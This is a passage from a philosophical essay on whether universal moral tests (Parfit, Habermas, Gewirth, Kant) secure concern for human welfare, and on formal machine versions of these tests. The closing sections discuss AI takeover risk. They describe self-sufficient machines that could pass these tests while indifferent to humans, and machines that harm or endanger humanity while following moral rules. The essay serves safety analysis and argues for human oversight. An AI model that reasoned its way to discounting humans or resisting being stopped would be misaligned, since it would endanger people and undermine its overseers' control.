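4. Nobody has conflicting reasons strong enough to make this choice irrational.
5. There are no other principles that everyone could rationally will.
6. Everyone therefore ought to follow the optimific principles.

The fourth and fifth premises are the most surprising. Suppose the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one of the rocks. The lone swimmer would die under a principle of saving the greater number, but Parfit thinks this swimmer could still rationally will that principle, because the deaths of five other people also matter a great deal. The lone swimmer could also rationally prefer his own survival, but the five could not rationally will a principle of saving him, which would be worse for them and worse overall. The principle of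 saving the five is therefore the only one that everyone could rationally will.

Scanlon's original test has more trouble here, since being left to die is equally bad for each of the six. It seems to imply that we should toss a coin, which gives everybody an even chance. Some contractualists accept this, while others argue that a coin toss gives no weight to the extra people on the first rock.

The fourth premise is less convincing when one person must bear a terrible burden so that many better-off people can each gain a little. Jones would have to be remarkably public-spirited to will that he stay in agony so that others can watch a football match. Parfit could reply that the optimific principles would require the broadcaster to rescue him. This may be true, but in other cases the benefits to the many could still be large enough to outweigh the burden on one person.

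Parfit also argued that the best version of Scanlon's theory supports the same principles. To get this result, he allowed two kinds of objection that Scanlon had excluded, those made on behalf of groups and those that appeal to how good or bad an outcome is overall. Scanlon replied in 2011 that allowing them makes the theory much more demanding. He also said that how surprising we find Parfit's conclusion about Kant depends partly on how close the theories are to Kant's own. This criticism seems fair, because Kant asks whether an agent can will a law without contradiction. It is much less surprising that a test based on reasons to care about everybody's well-being leads to rules that promote it.

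Parfit answers that he has discarded some of Kant's theory to save the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that his argument aims only to show that plausible versions of the theories need not conflict. The argument succeeds better by that standard, but its third premise is a claim about what we have reason to care about, and it doesn't follow from the idea of universal law.

Parfit's formula also faces a problem when not everyone accepts a principle. Suikkanen discusses Parfit's example of the rule "Do not be violent unless some other people endorse violent rules", which tells us to kill as many people as we can if others do endorse such rules. Nobody would be violent if everybody accepted this rule, but following it in the real world, where some people endorse violent rules, would be a catastrophe. Parfit responds by requiring a principle to pass the test at every level of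 acceptance, so that it has to protect people from those who reject it.

### Asking the people affected

Everyone's interests matter in Parfit's formula, but one person could apply it alone. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks that moral principles need actual discussion. In his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects can freely accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance would have for everyone's interests.

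Finlayson, in *Does Hegel's Critique of Kant's Moral Theory Apply to Discourse Ethics?*, explains how Habermas supports this principle. Anyone who seriously argues with others is trying to reach agreement through reasons, and implicitly accepts certain rules, for example that nobody may silence a participant or use any force except that of the better argument. Someone who threatens an opponent while claiming to argue with him commits a "performative contradiction", because his conduct conflicts with what arguing involves.

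Habermas admits that these rules alone would not show why moral principles bind us once the discussion is over. He therefore adds a second premise, that the participants know what it means to discuss whether people should adopt a norm. Such a discussion involves setting aside their own perspective and empathising with other people's needs, which introduces concern for welfare into the argument. Finlayson notes that the premise risks bringing in culturally specific assumptions about the moral importance of interests and needs.

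A norm of indifference would fail this test, because people in desperate need could not freely accept its effects on them. The test also deals well with the problem of how to describe an act. When the collector tested his maxim alone, nobody was there to challenge his description of the village as "huts that stand in the way", but in a discussion the villagers would point out that they live there.

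Habermas thinks that Hegel's charge of emptiness does not apply to his theory because, although his principle is formal, people supply its content by bringing their own interests and proposed norms to the discussion. Finlayson agrees that neither Kant's principle nor Habermas's is empty in the crude sense, but he argues that a version of Hegel's criticism still applies because Habermas distinguishes too sharply between universal and particular interests.

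The difficulty is deciding whether everyone must accept a norm because of the same interest. Finlayson imagines a farming co-operative of atheist vegetarians and religious believers who eat meat. They all agree that it is wrong to eat pork, but neither group accepts the other's reason. If people can accept a norm because of different interests, this one is valid, although it rests on a coincidence. Habermas wanted his principle to distinguish an agreement based on good reasons from this sort of overlap.

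If everyone must have exactly the same interest in a norm, very few norms will pass. A norm protecting clean air might, because everyone shares an interest in clean air. But your interest is in avoiding your pain and mine is in avoiding my pain, so we don't strictly have the same interest in a norm against causing pain. Finlayson argues that discourse ethics would then struggle to justify norms that almost everyone accepts. This would be a serious failure to protect human welfare, since it would threaten even the weakest grade of concern.

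Habermas accepts that discussion will justify few norms. A better reply would be to adopt Finlayson's suggestion of allowing interests that have the same form but a different object for each person, such as each parent's interest in caring for his or her own children. This would cover the interest in avoiding pain, and it seems quite close to what Habermas needs. Finlayson warns that it would also force Habermas to give up his strict separation of justice from questions about how to live well.

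### From needing something to having a right to it

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) tried to do without any such premise about empathy. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that agents who deny that other agents have rights to freedom and well-being contradict themselves, whatever they value. If he is right, something close to a guarantee of concern for human welfare follows from agency and consistency alone.

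Suppose a woman is planting an orchard. She acts voluntarily and for a purpose, so she must regard her purpose as good, at least in the sense of being worth pursuing. She could not pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so she must regard her own freedom and well-being as necessary goods. By "well-being" Gewirth means the conditions people need to act successfully, beginning with life and health, rather than happiness. According to Gewirth, she must then hold that other people ought not to take these goods from her, which amounts to claiming a right to them. Her only ground for this claim is that she is an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so she must grant them the same right.

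Gewirth concludes that we must act in accordance with the rights of the people we affect as well as our own. He thinks this includes a duty to help. If a passer-by could save a drowning person without comparable loss to himself, he must do so, and a maxim of indifference therefore fails.

Most critics accept the last step of Gewirth's argument, that if the woman claims a right only because she is an agent, she cannot deny it to other agents. They object to the earlier step from "I need this" to "I have a right to this". Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), argued that an agent can want others not to interfere without thinking they have a duty not to. A chess player needs her queen to win, but she doesn't think her opponent ought not to capture it.

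Gewirth can reply that nobody has to play chess, whereas every agent needs freedom and well-being to do anything. If the woman denies that others ought to leave her these things, she accepts that they may take them even though she must have them, which seems inconsistent.

However, two shipwrecked sailors may find a plank that can support only one of them. Each needs the plank for every purpose he has, but neither has to think that the other has a duty to let go. Each can accept that no rule forbids the other to take the plank, while doing all he can to keep it himself. Deryck Beyleveld has defended Gewirth's argument at length against objections of this kind, but I think the sailors' attitude is coherent. Needing the plank and planning to keep it don't commit either sailor to a view about other people's duties.

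Even if the disputed step is sound, a self-sufficient agent may have reason to claim fewer rights than Gewirth's argument requires. It might need others to leave it alone, and so claim a right against interference. But it would never need their help, so it would have no reason to claim a right to help or, therefore, to grant one to others. Gewirth's argument might then show that such an agent must not harm people without showing that it must rescue them.

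### Who has to be able to agree?

All these tests refer to "everyone", "all" or "no one", but their results depend on who belongs to the group. To illustrate with the collectors on the beach, suppose each collector loses 1 if the village keeps its access, and each of five villagers loses 2 if the collectors shut them out. These illustrative numbers measure how heavily each loss burdens the person who bears it. The table compares Scanlon's method, which weighs single objections against each other, with a simple consequentialist method, which adds up the losses.

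| Parties to the test | Losses if the village keeps its access | Losses if the collectors shut it out | Comparing single objections | Adding up losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two collectors | 1 each, 2 in total | None | Shut the village out | Shut the village out |
| Two collectors and five villagers | 1 each, 2 in total | 2 each, 10 in total | Keep access | Keep access |
| Eleven collectors and five villagers | 1 each, 11 in total | 2 each, 10 in total | Keep access | Shut the village out |

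When only the collectors are parties, both methods leave out the villagers. A veil of ignorance would not help if the chooser behind it could turn out to be any collector but never a villager. Including the villagers protects them under both methods, but if we add up losses, those of enough collectors can outweigh the villagers' losses.

Some philosophers would include only agents who can bargain. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), treats morality as a set of constraints that self-interested people would accept because everybody gains from them. On this view, the collectors have a reason to make a deal with the villagers if the villagers can wreck the shell beds or offer useful work, but the villagers have nothing to bargain with if the collectors can keep them away without losing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people in the distant future are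 in the same position, because our decisions affect them enormously and theirs cannot affect us.

Scanlon's test deals with future people more easily, because it relies on the objections people could make rather than on what they can offer. If we build a power plant that will leak radiation in two hundred years, we can ask whether the people living nearby then could reasonably reject a principle allowing it. But some future people will owe their existence to the choice itself. In one of Parfit's examples, a woman has a child in winter, although she could have had a different, much healthier child in summer. The winter child has a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed, so it is hard to see what objection he could make. Parfit took this as a further reason to let people appeal to the goodness of outcomes.

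Animals, infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot assess principles. Suikkanen points out that if only beings able to object can have a reason to object, no dog could reject a principle that allowed people to boil it alive for fun. Dog lovers could object because the idea distresses them, but the dog's suffering would then matter only because it distressed people. Scanlon suggests that a trustee could object on the dog's behalf. This would protect the dog, but people appoint trustees only for beings whose interests they already think they should consider. Scanlon also allows that our duties to animals may belong to a part of morality that his theory does not cover.

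Parties with inhuman ends raise the opposite problem, because including them could weaken the protection of everyone else. In the table, a collector loses only 1 when he has to share the beach. That figure reflects a human point of view. The collector values only shells, so he might say that he loses far more than any villager. Scanlon would answer that objections must rest on "generic reasons", which do not depend on an individual's aims or tastes and which we identify from common knowledge about what people have reason to want. Among human beings, this is a sensible way to stop eccentrics from rejecting every principle they dislike. But if most of the population were collectors, the common knowledge about what people have reason to want would be mainly about shells.

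Habermas's principle may produce no answer in such a population. The villagers cannot accept exclusion from the beach, and collectors who feel no empathy will not accept sharing it, so neither norm is valid. The stronger side would then probably get its way. Habermas could reply that people without empathy are not properly taking part in a moral discussion, but excluding them would assume from the start that other people's needs must count.

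On Parfit's view, the collectors do have reasons to care about the villagers, so they could rationally will a principle that keeps the beach open. Street thinks that an agent's reasons depend on the values the agent starts with. If she is right, a collector who values nothing but shells could not rationally will a principle that left him with fewer shells, and there may be no principle about the beach that everyone could will. Parfit's formula therefore rules out indifference even in a world of collectors, provided his theory of reasons is true, but it gives a collector no new motive to follow it.

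Suikkanen argues that the contractualist framework is flexible enough to match any plausible ethical view. If we change whose reasons count, or how strong we take them to be, we get different principles. Someone who starts with equal concern for all human beings can therefore construct a universal test that protects them very well and helps settle conflicts between their interests. But the test will protect human welfare only to the extent that it counts human interests. The collectors could use the same framework, count only the burdens on collectors, and reach a principle for the beach that none of them could reasonably reject.

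## What happens when the test is programmed into a machine?

To program a universal test into a machine, someone has to specify whose interests count, a decision that a person applying the test can make without noticing. The programmer has to write it down because a computer draws conclusions only from the premises it has. Several researchers have put Kant's principles into formal logic, mostly hoping to build machines that behave ethically. Their work also helps check Kant's argument for helping others, because they have to list the facts and aims the argument depends on.

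### The first attempts

Thomas Powers raised the possibility of programming the test into a machine in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006). He suggested three kinds of logic that might suit the test, but Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, note that he did not work any of them out in detail. He also worried that Kant relies on extra principles that have exceptions. This is a problem because in standard logic a single exception refutes a general rule. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, gives the example of Kant's argument against suicide, which uses the claim that self-love exists to further life. Someone could accept this claim in general and still allow a person to die to save the people he loves.

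In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) built a working version of the test in Isabelle, a system that searches for proofs and checks them, by adding about 100 lines of code to an existing logic of obligation. The central axiom follows the practical reading of contradiction, so it forbids a maxim that would stop achieving its goal if everyone adopted it. Writing this axiom exposed a small problem that Singh had not found in the philosophical literature. The logic was inconsistent unless it excluded maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast".

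The program proves that lying is wrong and joking is permissible. It does so from Singh's assumptions that a liar needs somebody to believe him, that a joker does not, and that nobody believes a statement if everyone utters it falsely. The program also permits a lie to a murderer who hides his intentions while looking for his victim. Singh adds several assumptions about belief for this case, but according to a comment in the code, they are too weak to forbid the lie and the proof doesn't use them. The lie is therefore permissible because the program has not been given a fact that would make it self-defeating, and a cruel act could pass for the same reason.

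Singh checked the program against eight tests, such as whether obligations ever contradict each other and whether the program can forbid killing. It passed all eight. Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passed two, and the underlying logic passed none. None of the tests checks for a duty to help others.

### Olson's logic

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) sets out a logic called FULL (Formula of the Universal Law Logic), which includes a duty to help. Other researchers have given machines rules such as "do not harm" or "you must help others". Olson objects that these rules ignore the agent's purpose and that nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. For example, a plain rule against harm would stop a surgeon from operating. Olson intends FULL to judge maxims without built-in moral intuition, provided someone supplies enough ordinary facts about the world.

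A maxim in FULL has the form "I will do this act for this purpose". Olson leaves out the circumstances, because people could tailor them to get the verdict they wanted. Replacing the names in a maxim with variables turns it into a universal law. Suppose Karli wants money to travel and plans to get it by making a false promise to Jan. The law is then "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone".

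If M is the maxim, UL(M) its universal law and Γ the list of background facts, the rule is:

M is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from Γ, Wills(Karli, UL(M)) and Wills(Karli, M).

Contradictions can arise because FULL also contains principles about willing and acting:

- An agent that wills something does not will its opposite.
- An agent that wills something also wills whatever follows from it.
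- An agent that wills anything is alive.
- An agent that acts for a purpose performs the act and wills the purpose, and the act is a cause of the purpose.

None of these principles mentions anyone's welfare, so the verdicts depend heavily on the background facts. In the false promise case, the important facts are that a promise brings in money only if somebody believes it, and that people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. Karli wills that her promise gets her the money when she wills her maxim, but in willing the law she wills a world where it doesn't.

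The fact about belief is too strong, because it implies that a single lie anywhere ends all trust. Karli's own false promise would then produce the contradiction even without the universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies and plans to add terms like "few" and "most" to the logic.

### Why Karli must help someone

Karli's next maxim is never to help others, so that she has time for leisure. Olson uses two background facts to show that it is impermissible. B1 is that all agents will time for leisure. B2 is that no agent is alive unless some other agent helps it. The proof then runs as follows:

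1. Karli wills the universal law that everyone who wills leisure helps nobody.
2. By B1, everyone wills leisure, so she wills that nobody helps anybody, including her.
3. By B2, nobody lives without help, so she wills that she is not alive.
4. She also wills her maxim. Since acting on a maxim involves willing, and willing requires being alive, she wills that she is alive.
5. She therefore wills two opposite things, and her maxim is impermissible.

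In FULL, an act is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Olson concludes that Karli must help at least one agent.

Kant said only that the indifferent man might one day need help, and he thought the human race could survive universal indifference. B2 implies that nobody would survive it. Olson defends this premise by pointing out that we need people to feed us as infants and doctors to treat us when we are sick. The premise gives the proof an advantage over Kant's argument, because Sidgwick's strong man would die in a world of egoists and so can no longer calculate that he would do better in one.

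Step 4 deals with people who would rather die than accept help by making every agent will to stay alive, whatever else it wants. This goes too far because the formulas carry no dates. Suppose a mother knowingly gives her life to save her child. She must be alive to will the rescue, and she will be dead as a result of it. By Olson's principles she wills both, so the rescue is impermissible whether or not anyone else does the same. Adding dates would solve this, since she could will to be alive now and dead later. However, an agent that had needed no help so far could then will to stay alive until it finished its work and to receive no help after that.

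### A machine that needs no help

Olson does not discuss an agent for which B2 is false, but the same rules apply to one. Suppose every agent is a machine that generates its own power, repairs itself and can deal with any accident. One such machine's maxim is never to help others, so that it has time for leisure. B1 still holds but B2 does not. The machine still wills that nobody help anybody, but it no longer follows that it wills its own death.

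The premises entail no other contradiction, because they can all be true together in a world where every machine is running and has its leisure, but none ever helps another. This includes the premise that the machine wills the law and its own maxim. The maxim is therefore permissible. The purpose makes no difference to this result, so a machine that refused to help because it wanted more time to make paperclips would also pass.

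The case is less simple if the machine operates among humans who do need help. By B1, every human wills leisure, and so is alive. Under the universal law nobody would help them, so none of them would be alive. Since the machine wills whatever follows from the law and the background facts, it wills that humans be both alive and dead. Its maxim is therefore still impermissible under the rules as Olson has written them.

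The same reasoning that seems to show concern for humans would also forbid chess. Suppose Karli plays chess for leisure, while Jan also wants leisure but never plays. Under the universal law Jan would play, but the background facts say that Jan does not. Karli therefore wills both that Jan plays and that Jan does not, so the test forbids her to play chess because not everybody shares her hobby. To avoid such results, a programmer has to exclude from the imagined world any facts that the law would change. If humans would die without help, the fact that they are alive has to be excluded too.

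B1 then has to be the claim that every *living* agent wills leisure, and the contradiction disappears. The machine can will a world in which humans have died out while it enjoys its leisure, because this conflicts with nothing else it wills.

Olson adds a default rule that a maxim is impermissible if the system cannot prove it permissible. In theory, this rule does not affect the machine's maxim of never helping, because the absence of a contradiction is enough to make the maxim permissible. In a running program, the rule could protect people, since a search that has found no contradiction after an hour has not proved that there is none. Until the program established that the maxim was consistent, the rule would forbid the machine from adopting it.

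But if the program had not checked the opposite maxim either, it would also instruct the machine not to help anyone. Under Olson's definition of obligation, the machine would then have a duty both to help and not to help. The delay would probably also be short, because Singh has already used a tool that looks for small imaginary worlds in which a set of premises is true.

### What the derived duty requires

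The duty is weak even for Karli, who does need help. The formula requires her to help "some agent", so she could satisfy it by repairing a machine and never helping a human being. It does not even exclude helping herself. The purpose in the formula is still her own leisure so, strictly, she must help some agent in order to have time for leisure.

Olson also explains that, in general, a contradiction in the will gives the agent an imperfect duty to adopt the end that the maxim threatened. In this proof that end is being alive, so Karli must adopt her own survival as an end. The proof does not make another person's welfare one of her final ends.

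Individual refusals are easier to justify than a general policy of refusing. Suppose Karli decides not to help Jan, to have time for leisure. FULL replaces Jan's name with "someone", giving the law "everyone who wills leisure leaves someone unhelped". That is already true of almost everybody, and it does not threaten Karli's life. She could refuse everyone who asked her, one at a time, and each refusal would pass the test. Kant allowed latitude about whom to help, but presumably not enough to let Karli turn away everyone she meets.

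The proof against murder similarly relies on the agent's vulnerability. Olson adapts Korsgaard's example so that Karli kills a rival to get a job, and adds two facts. The first is that her plan works only if nobody murders her, and the second is that somebody else wants to be hired over her. But a machine that could restore itself from a backup after every attack might hold its job securely even if everyone killed their rivals. The first fact would then be false of the machine, so the proof would not apply to it.

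Olson contrasts the murder with surgery. If Karli is a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life, her maxim passes, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did the same. This verdict is right, but it doesn't depend on the patient's willingness, because surgery would usually still save lives if surgeons operated on people who had refused. One could reply that people would then stay away from hospitals, but the programmer would have to add this as a further fact.

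These consequences for machines, chess players and surgeons are not Olson's findings. Olson does acknowledge a related limitation, that somebody has to describe the act before the logic can be applied to it. A maxim on which Karli "destroys a collection of cells" might be permissible. Olson accepts that choosing a proper description probably still requires moral judgment, and claims only to have reduced how much intuition humans must supply.

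### Adding concern for others

Lindner and Bentzen programmed the Formula of Humanity instead. Their program takes as input the possible actions, their consequences, the agent's goals, the "moral patients" (the people whom the agent must consider) and who gains or loses from each event. On Lindner and Bentzen's first reading, the agent treats someone as a means if an event that brings about the agent's goal also affects that person. It treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none harms them. An action is permissible if the agent also treats as an end everyone it treats as a means.

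The test can be very strict. If Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia, he acts wrongly, even though everyone ends up happier. He must also have Alice's happiness as a goal. This requirement is close to the strongest grade of concern for welfare, but Bob owes that concern only to people he uses.

If Bob walks past while Alice is drowning, he is not using her, so the program permits it. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle", based on Kant's remark that we should further other people's ends as far as we can. It requires the agent to choose a permissible action whose goals benefit the most people. In their example Bob has no goal in walking past, so he must rescue Alice. But if he walks past because he wants to finish his book, each action has a goal that benefits one person, and he may choose either.

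Lindner and Bentzen mention another possible condition, preventing harm to as many people as possible, which would break the tie in Alice's favour. The meritorious principle considers only how many people benefit, not how much they gain. A machine following it alone would hand out sweets to three children rather than save one from drowning. If the programmer leaves Alice off the list of moral patients, her death makes no difference to the result.

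*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) makes a larger proposal, in which ethical principles state what must be true for an act to be ethical and observation is used to check whether it is true. Its generalisation principle resembles the universal law test. Someone who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it could not believe that he would still get away with it if everyone with these reasons stole, since shops would install better security. A survey of shop owners could provide evidence for this.

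Kim and colleagues supplement generalisation with a utilitarian principle to protect people's welfare. Among the acts that satisfy the other principles, the agent must choose the one with the greatest expected benefit to everyone affected. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, explains how an agent might come to accept such a principle. Suppose I pursue happiness for its own sake. If it is rational for me to choose happiness for myself, other things being equal, it must be rational to choose it for others. And part of valuing happiness is doing what I can to promote it.

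This argument starts from an agent that already values happiness. Kim and colleagues say that the logic of means and ends requires an agent to value *some* end for its own sake, and they give happiness as an example. If an agent's end were paperclips instead, the same reasoning would commit it to valuing paperclips wherever they are, and perhaps to helping others make them. Hooker also says, in his account of machines, that an agent need not have emotions or feelings. A machine without feelings might have no happiness of its own to generalise from.

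Hooker relies more on a third principle, respect for autonomy. An agent must not adopt a plan that it has to regard as inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan. He argues that if I override your plans for certain reasons, you could conceivably have the same reasons to override mine. I would then be endorsing interference with my own plans, and so deciding not to do what I have decided to do. He concludes that truly autonomous machines would not take over and oppress humans.

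If this argument works, it protects people from a machine that gives no weight to their happiness. It may even require rescuing people. Kim and colleagues hold that a driver who fails to brake for a pedestrian who has run into the road violates the pedestrian's autonomy, because the pedestrian's plans require staying alive. Alice's plans also require staying alive, so Bob would seem to violate her autonomy by walking past.

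But the step from endorsing interference to deciding against one's own plan is doubtful. A wrestler who tries to pin his opponent accepts that the opponent may try to pin him, without thereby deciding to be pinned. A machine could likewise accept that anyone with its reasons may try to stop it, and still carry on with its plan. Hooker would need to show that endorsing someone else's attempt commits the machine to the attempt succeeding.

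The autonomy principle also protects only ethical plans, and Kim and colleagues count a plan as unethical if it fails the utilitarian principle. If a person planned to spend the evening at the theatre when she could do more good elsewhere, her plan would be unethical by this standard. A machine could then interfere with it without violating her autonomy, although other principles might still limit what the machine did.

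The table applies these rules to a case in which Bob lets Alice drown so he can finish his book. The verdicts are inferences from the published rules, on the assumption that Bob expects to manage without being rescued himself.

| Rule | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Singh's axiom | Permits it | Bob would still finish his book if everyone did the same |
| Olson's rule | Permits it | Everyone can leave someone unhelped without endangering Bob |
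| Lindner and Bentzen's rule about means and ends | Permits it | Bob is not using Alice |
| Their meritorious principle | Permits it | Each action has a goal that benefits one person |
| Kim and colleagues' generalisation principle | Permits it | Bob's reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them |
| Their utilitarian principle | Forbids it | The agent counts Alice's happiness as well as Bob's |
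| Their autonomy principle | Forbids it, if we treat Bob like the driver | Alice's plans limit what Bob may do |

### Recognising a person

McDonald doubts that the generalisation principle can rule out ignoring people in need. A society of selfish egoists would be awful, but it does not seem impossible, and Kant himself thought the problem lay in willing it. Kim and colleagues test only whether an agent could act on its reasons in a world where everyone else did so too, so they have no equivalent of the contradiction in the will.

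He also finds the other two principles too demanding. If two guests at a party both want the last piece of brie, the one who reaches it first ruins the other's plan without doing anything wrong. And someone who asks a self-driving car to take her to the shop does not want the car to suggest a more beneficial errand.

McDonald would give the Formula of Humanity a larger role. He imagines a society where everyone agrees that a car may swerve into a smaller number of pedestrians to save its passengers when a crash is unavoidable. He argues that this policy satisfies all three of Kim and colleagues' principles but wrongly treats the pedestrians as mere means. The pedestrians may have accepted the policy when they bought their own cars, but he does not think this excuses killing them.

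However, the car may not be using the pedestrians at all, since the passengers would be just as safe if the pavement were empty. On Lindner and Bentzen's first reading, hitting the pedestrians is a side effect, so the policy does not treat them as means. On their second reading, an agent treats everyone its action directly affects as a means, so the policy fails the test. A programmer has to choose between the readings before the machine can determine whether to swerve.

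This supports McDonald's further argument that a machine would need ethical insight to apply the formula. Software could learn to distinguish human beings from other objects perfectly and still be unable to identify which beings are persons in the moral sense, since philosophers disagree about what makes someone a person and whether infants and animals qualify. In 2022 he also doubted that AI systems could imagine a world in which everyone acts on the same plan or reason about what it is rational to believe. Language models have since become much better at this kind of reasoning, but better reasoning would not by itself settle who counts as a person.

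### Testing maxims without a will

Sanwoolu (2025) is more optimistic about Kantian machines, while accepting that AI systems are not moral agents in Kant's sense because they have no free will and do not give themselves laws. But a child can tell the truth because her parents taught her to, long before she understands why honesty matters. Similarly, an AI system could run its maxims through the universal law test and act on the results, following moral constraints without being morally accountable.

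This seems right about perfect duties such as keeping promises. A machine that never makes false promises benefits the people who rely on it, regardless of what goes on inside it. The duty to help is a harder case, because a contradiction in the will requires a conflict with something else the agent must will. If the system has no will, the programmer has to simulate one. A simulated human being who might fall ill would have reason to reject universal indifference, but a simulated machine that needed only electricity, and could generate it, might not. The programmer can choose to simulate the human being, but would then be building human needs into the test, much as Rawls did.

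Sanwoolu chooses the universal law formula partly because Kant's other formulas place stricter requirements on reason and the will. Sanwoolu thinks this choice sacrifices nothing, since Kant regarded the formulas as equivalent and they should produce the same results. But the formulas give different results for a self-sufficient agent that never helps anyone. A machine is more plausibly self-sufficient than any human, so the choice of formula matters more for machines.

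The system would also have to formulate its own maxims. Sanwoolu suggests that transformer models, the kind of neural network behind current language models, have something that works like practical judgment, because they can pick out the parts of a text that matter in its context. To illustrate, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini in 2024 about Harry, who had baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's response was that Harry's maxim was to use such an oven even though it wastes energy, and that this maxim could not be a universal law because resources would run out and the environment would be harmed.

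Sanwoolu then asked for other possible maxims. Gemini suggested using whatever appliances are available, which it described as probably failing too, and using this oven because Harry could not afford a better one, which it described as "trickier". The verdict therefore depended on which maxim was used to describe Harry's action.

One conversation is weak evidence about what language models can do, but in this one Gemini mainly listed bad consequences and treated them as a contradiction, which is what Mill accused Kant of doing. Its answer was that the law would contradict the desire to have resources in future, although Harry's maxim contains no such desire. It did not show that Harry would be unable to bake bread if everyone used a bad oven. The concern for people and the environment in Gemini's answer probably came from the human writing it learned from. A language model may well give humane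 answers when someone asks it to universalise, but this is not evidence that universalising made the answers humane.

### Moral machines that are not safe

Hooker thinks that a fully autonomous machine would be ethical and therefore safe to live with. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro argues that an AI system can be morally aligned without being safe. He counts a system as morally aligned only if it has rules that can assess almost anything it might do, these rules largely guide its behaviour, and there is good reason to call them moral. He counts it as safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger humans. He is mainly concerned with extreme harms, such as human extinction.

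A system could follow a moral theory flawlessly and still be dangerous. D'Alessandro's example is a machine that sacrifices many human test subjects because this would produce the best results overall. A system could also behave badly and still be safe, such as a rude and dishonest chatbot that could talk only to a few researchers who knew not to take it seriously. D'Alessandro argues that standard versions of deontology need not make an advanced AI system especially safe, even though deontological theories usually include strong rules against causing harm.

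He explores the risks of the moderate, contractualist and non-aggregative versions. Moderate deontologists allow moral constraints to give way when enough is at stake. Scanlon's theory is contractualist, and it is also non-aggregative because it does not add up small complaints. Contractualism is related to Kant's universal law test, but a theory can be moderate or non-aggregative without using universalisability. His argument about these theories is therefore not a direct argument against machines that universalise their maxims.

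His general distinction between alignment and safety does apply to them. He says a system that simply treated making paperclips as the most choiceworthy action would not count as morally aligned, because nobody could reasonably call its rule moral. But a paperclip maker that acted only on maxims that passed Kant's test would be following a rule from a respected moral theory, so it would arguably count as aligned, although it would still be dangerous. If the orthogonality thesis is true, making the machine more intelligent would not correct this.

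D'Alessandro argues that we will rarely be sure a machine is following the correct moral principles. This is a reply to the objection that if it is following them, any harm it does must be justified. To be sure, we would have to be confident that we had chosen the right rules, that the machine had really adopted them, that it applied them correctly, and that any shortcuts it used were accurate. As an illustration, if we were 90% confident of each, and the four were independent, we could be only about 66% confident of all of them together.

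He also gives several reasons for putting safety first when the possible harm is extreme. We can usually reverse a safety measure, but not human extinction. There may be no objective moral truths to align a machine with, while we clearly have an interest in surviving. Even if there are such truths, we might have good reasons to resist a machine that would sacrifice humanity for their sake. Bernard Williams thought that loyalty to our own species could be such a reason.

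D'Alessandro allows that moral programming could improve how machines behave in many ordinary situations. But suppose an engineer installs the universal law test and later finds the machine dismantling hospitals for their metal. The machine may have misapplied the test or correctly applied it to a maxim that passes. On D'Alessandro's view, if enough lives are at stake, the engineer should stop the machine before finding out which.
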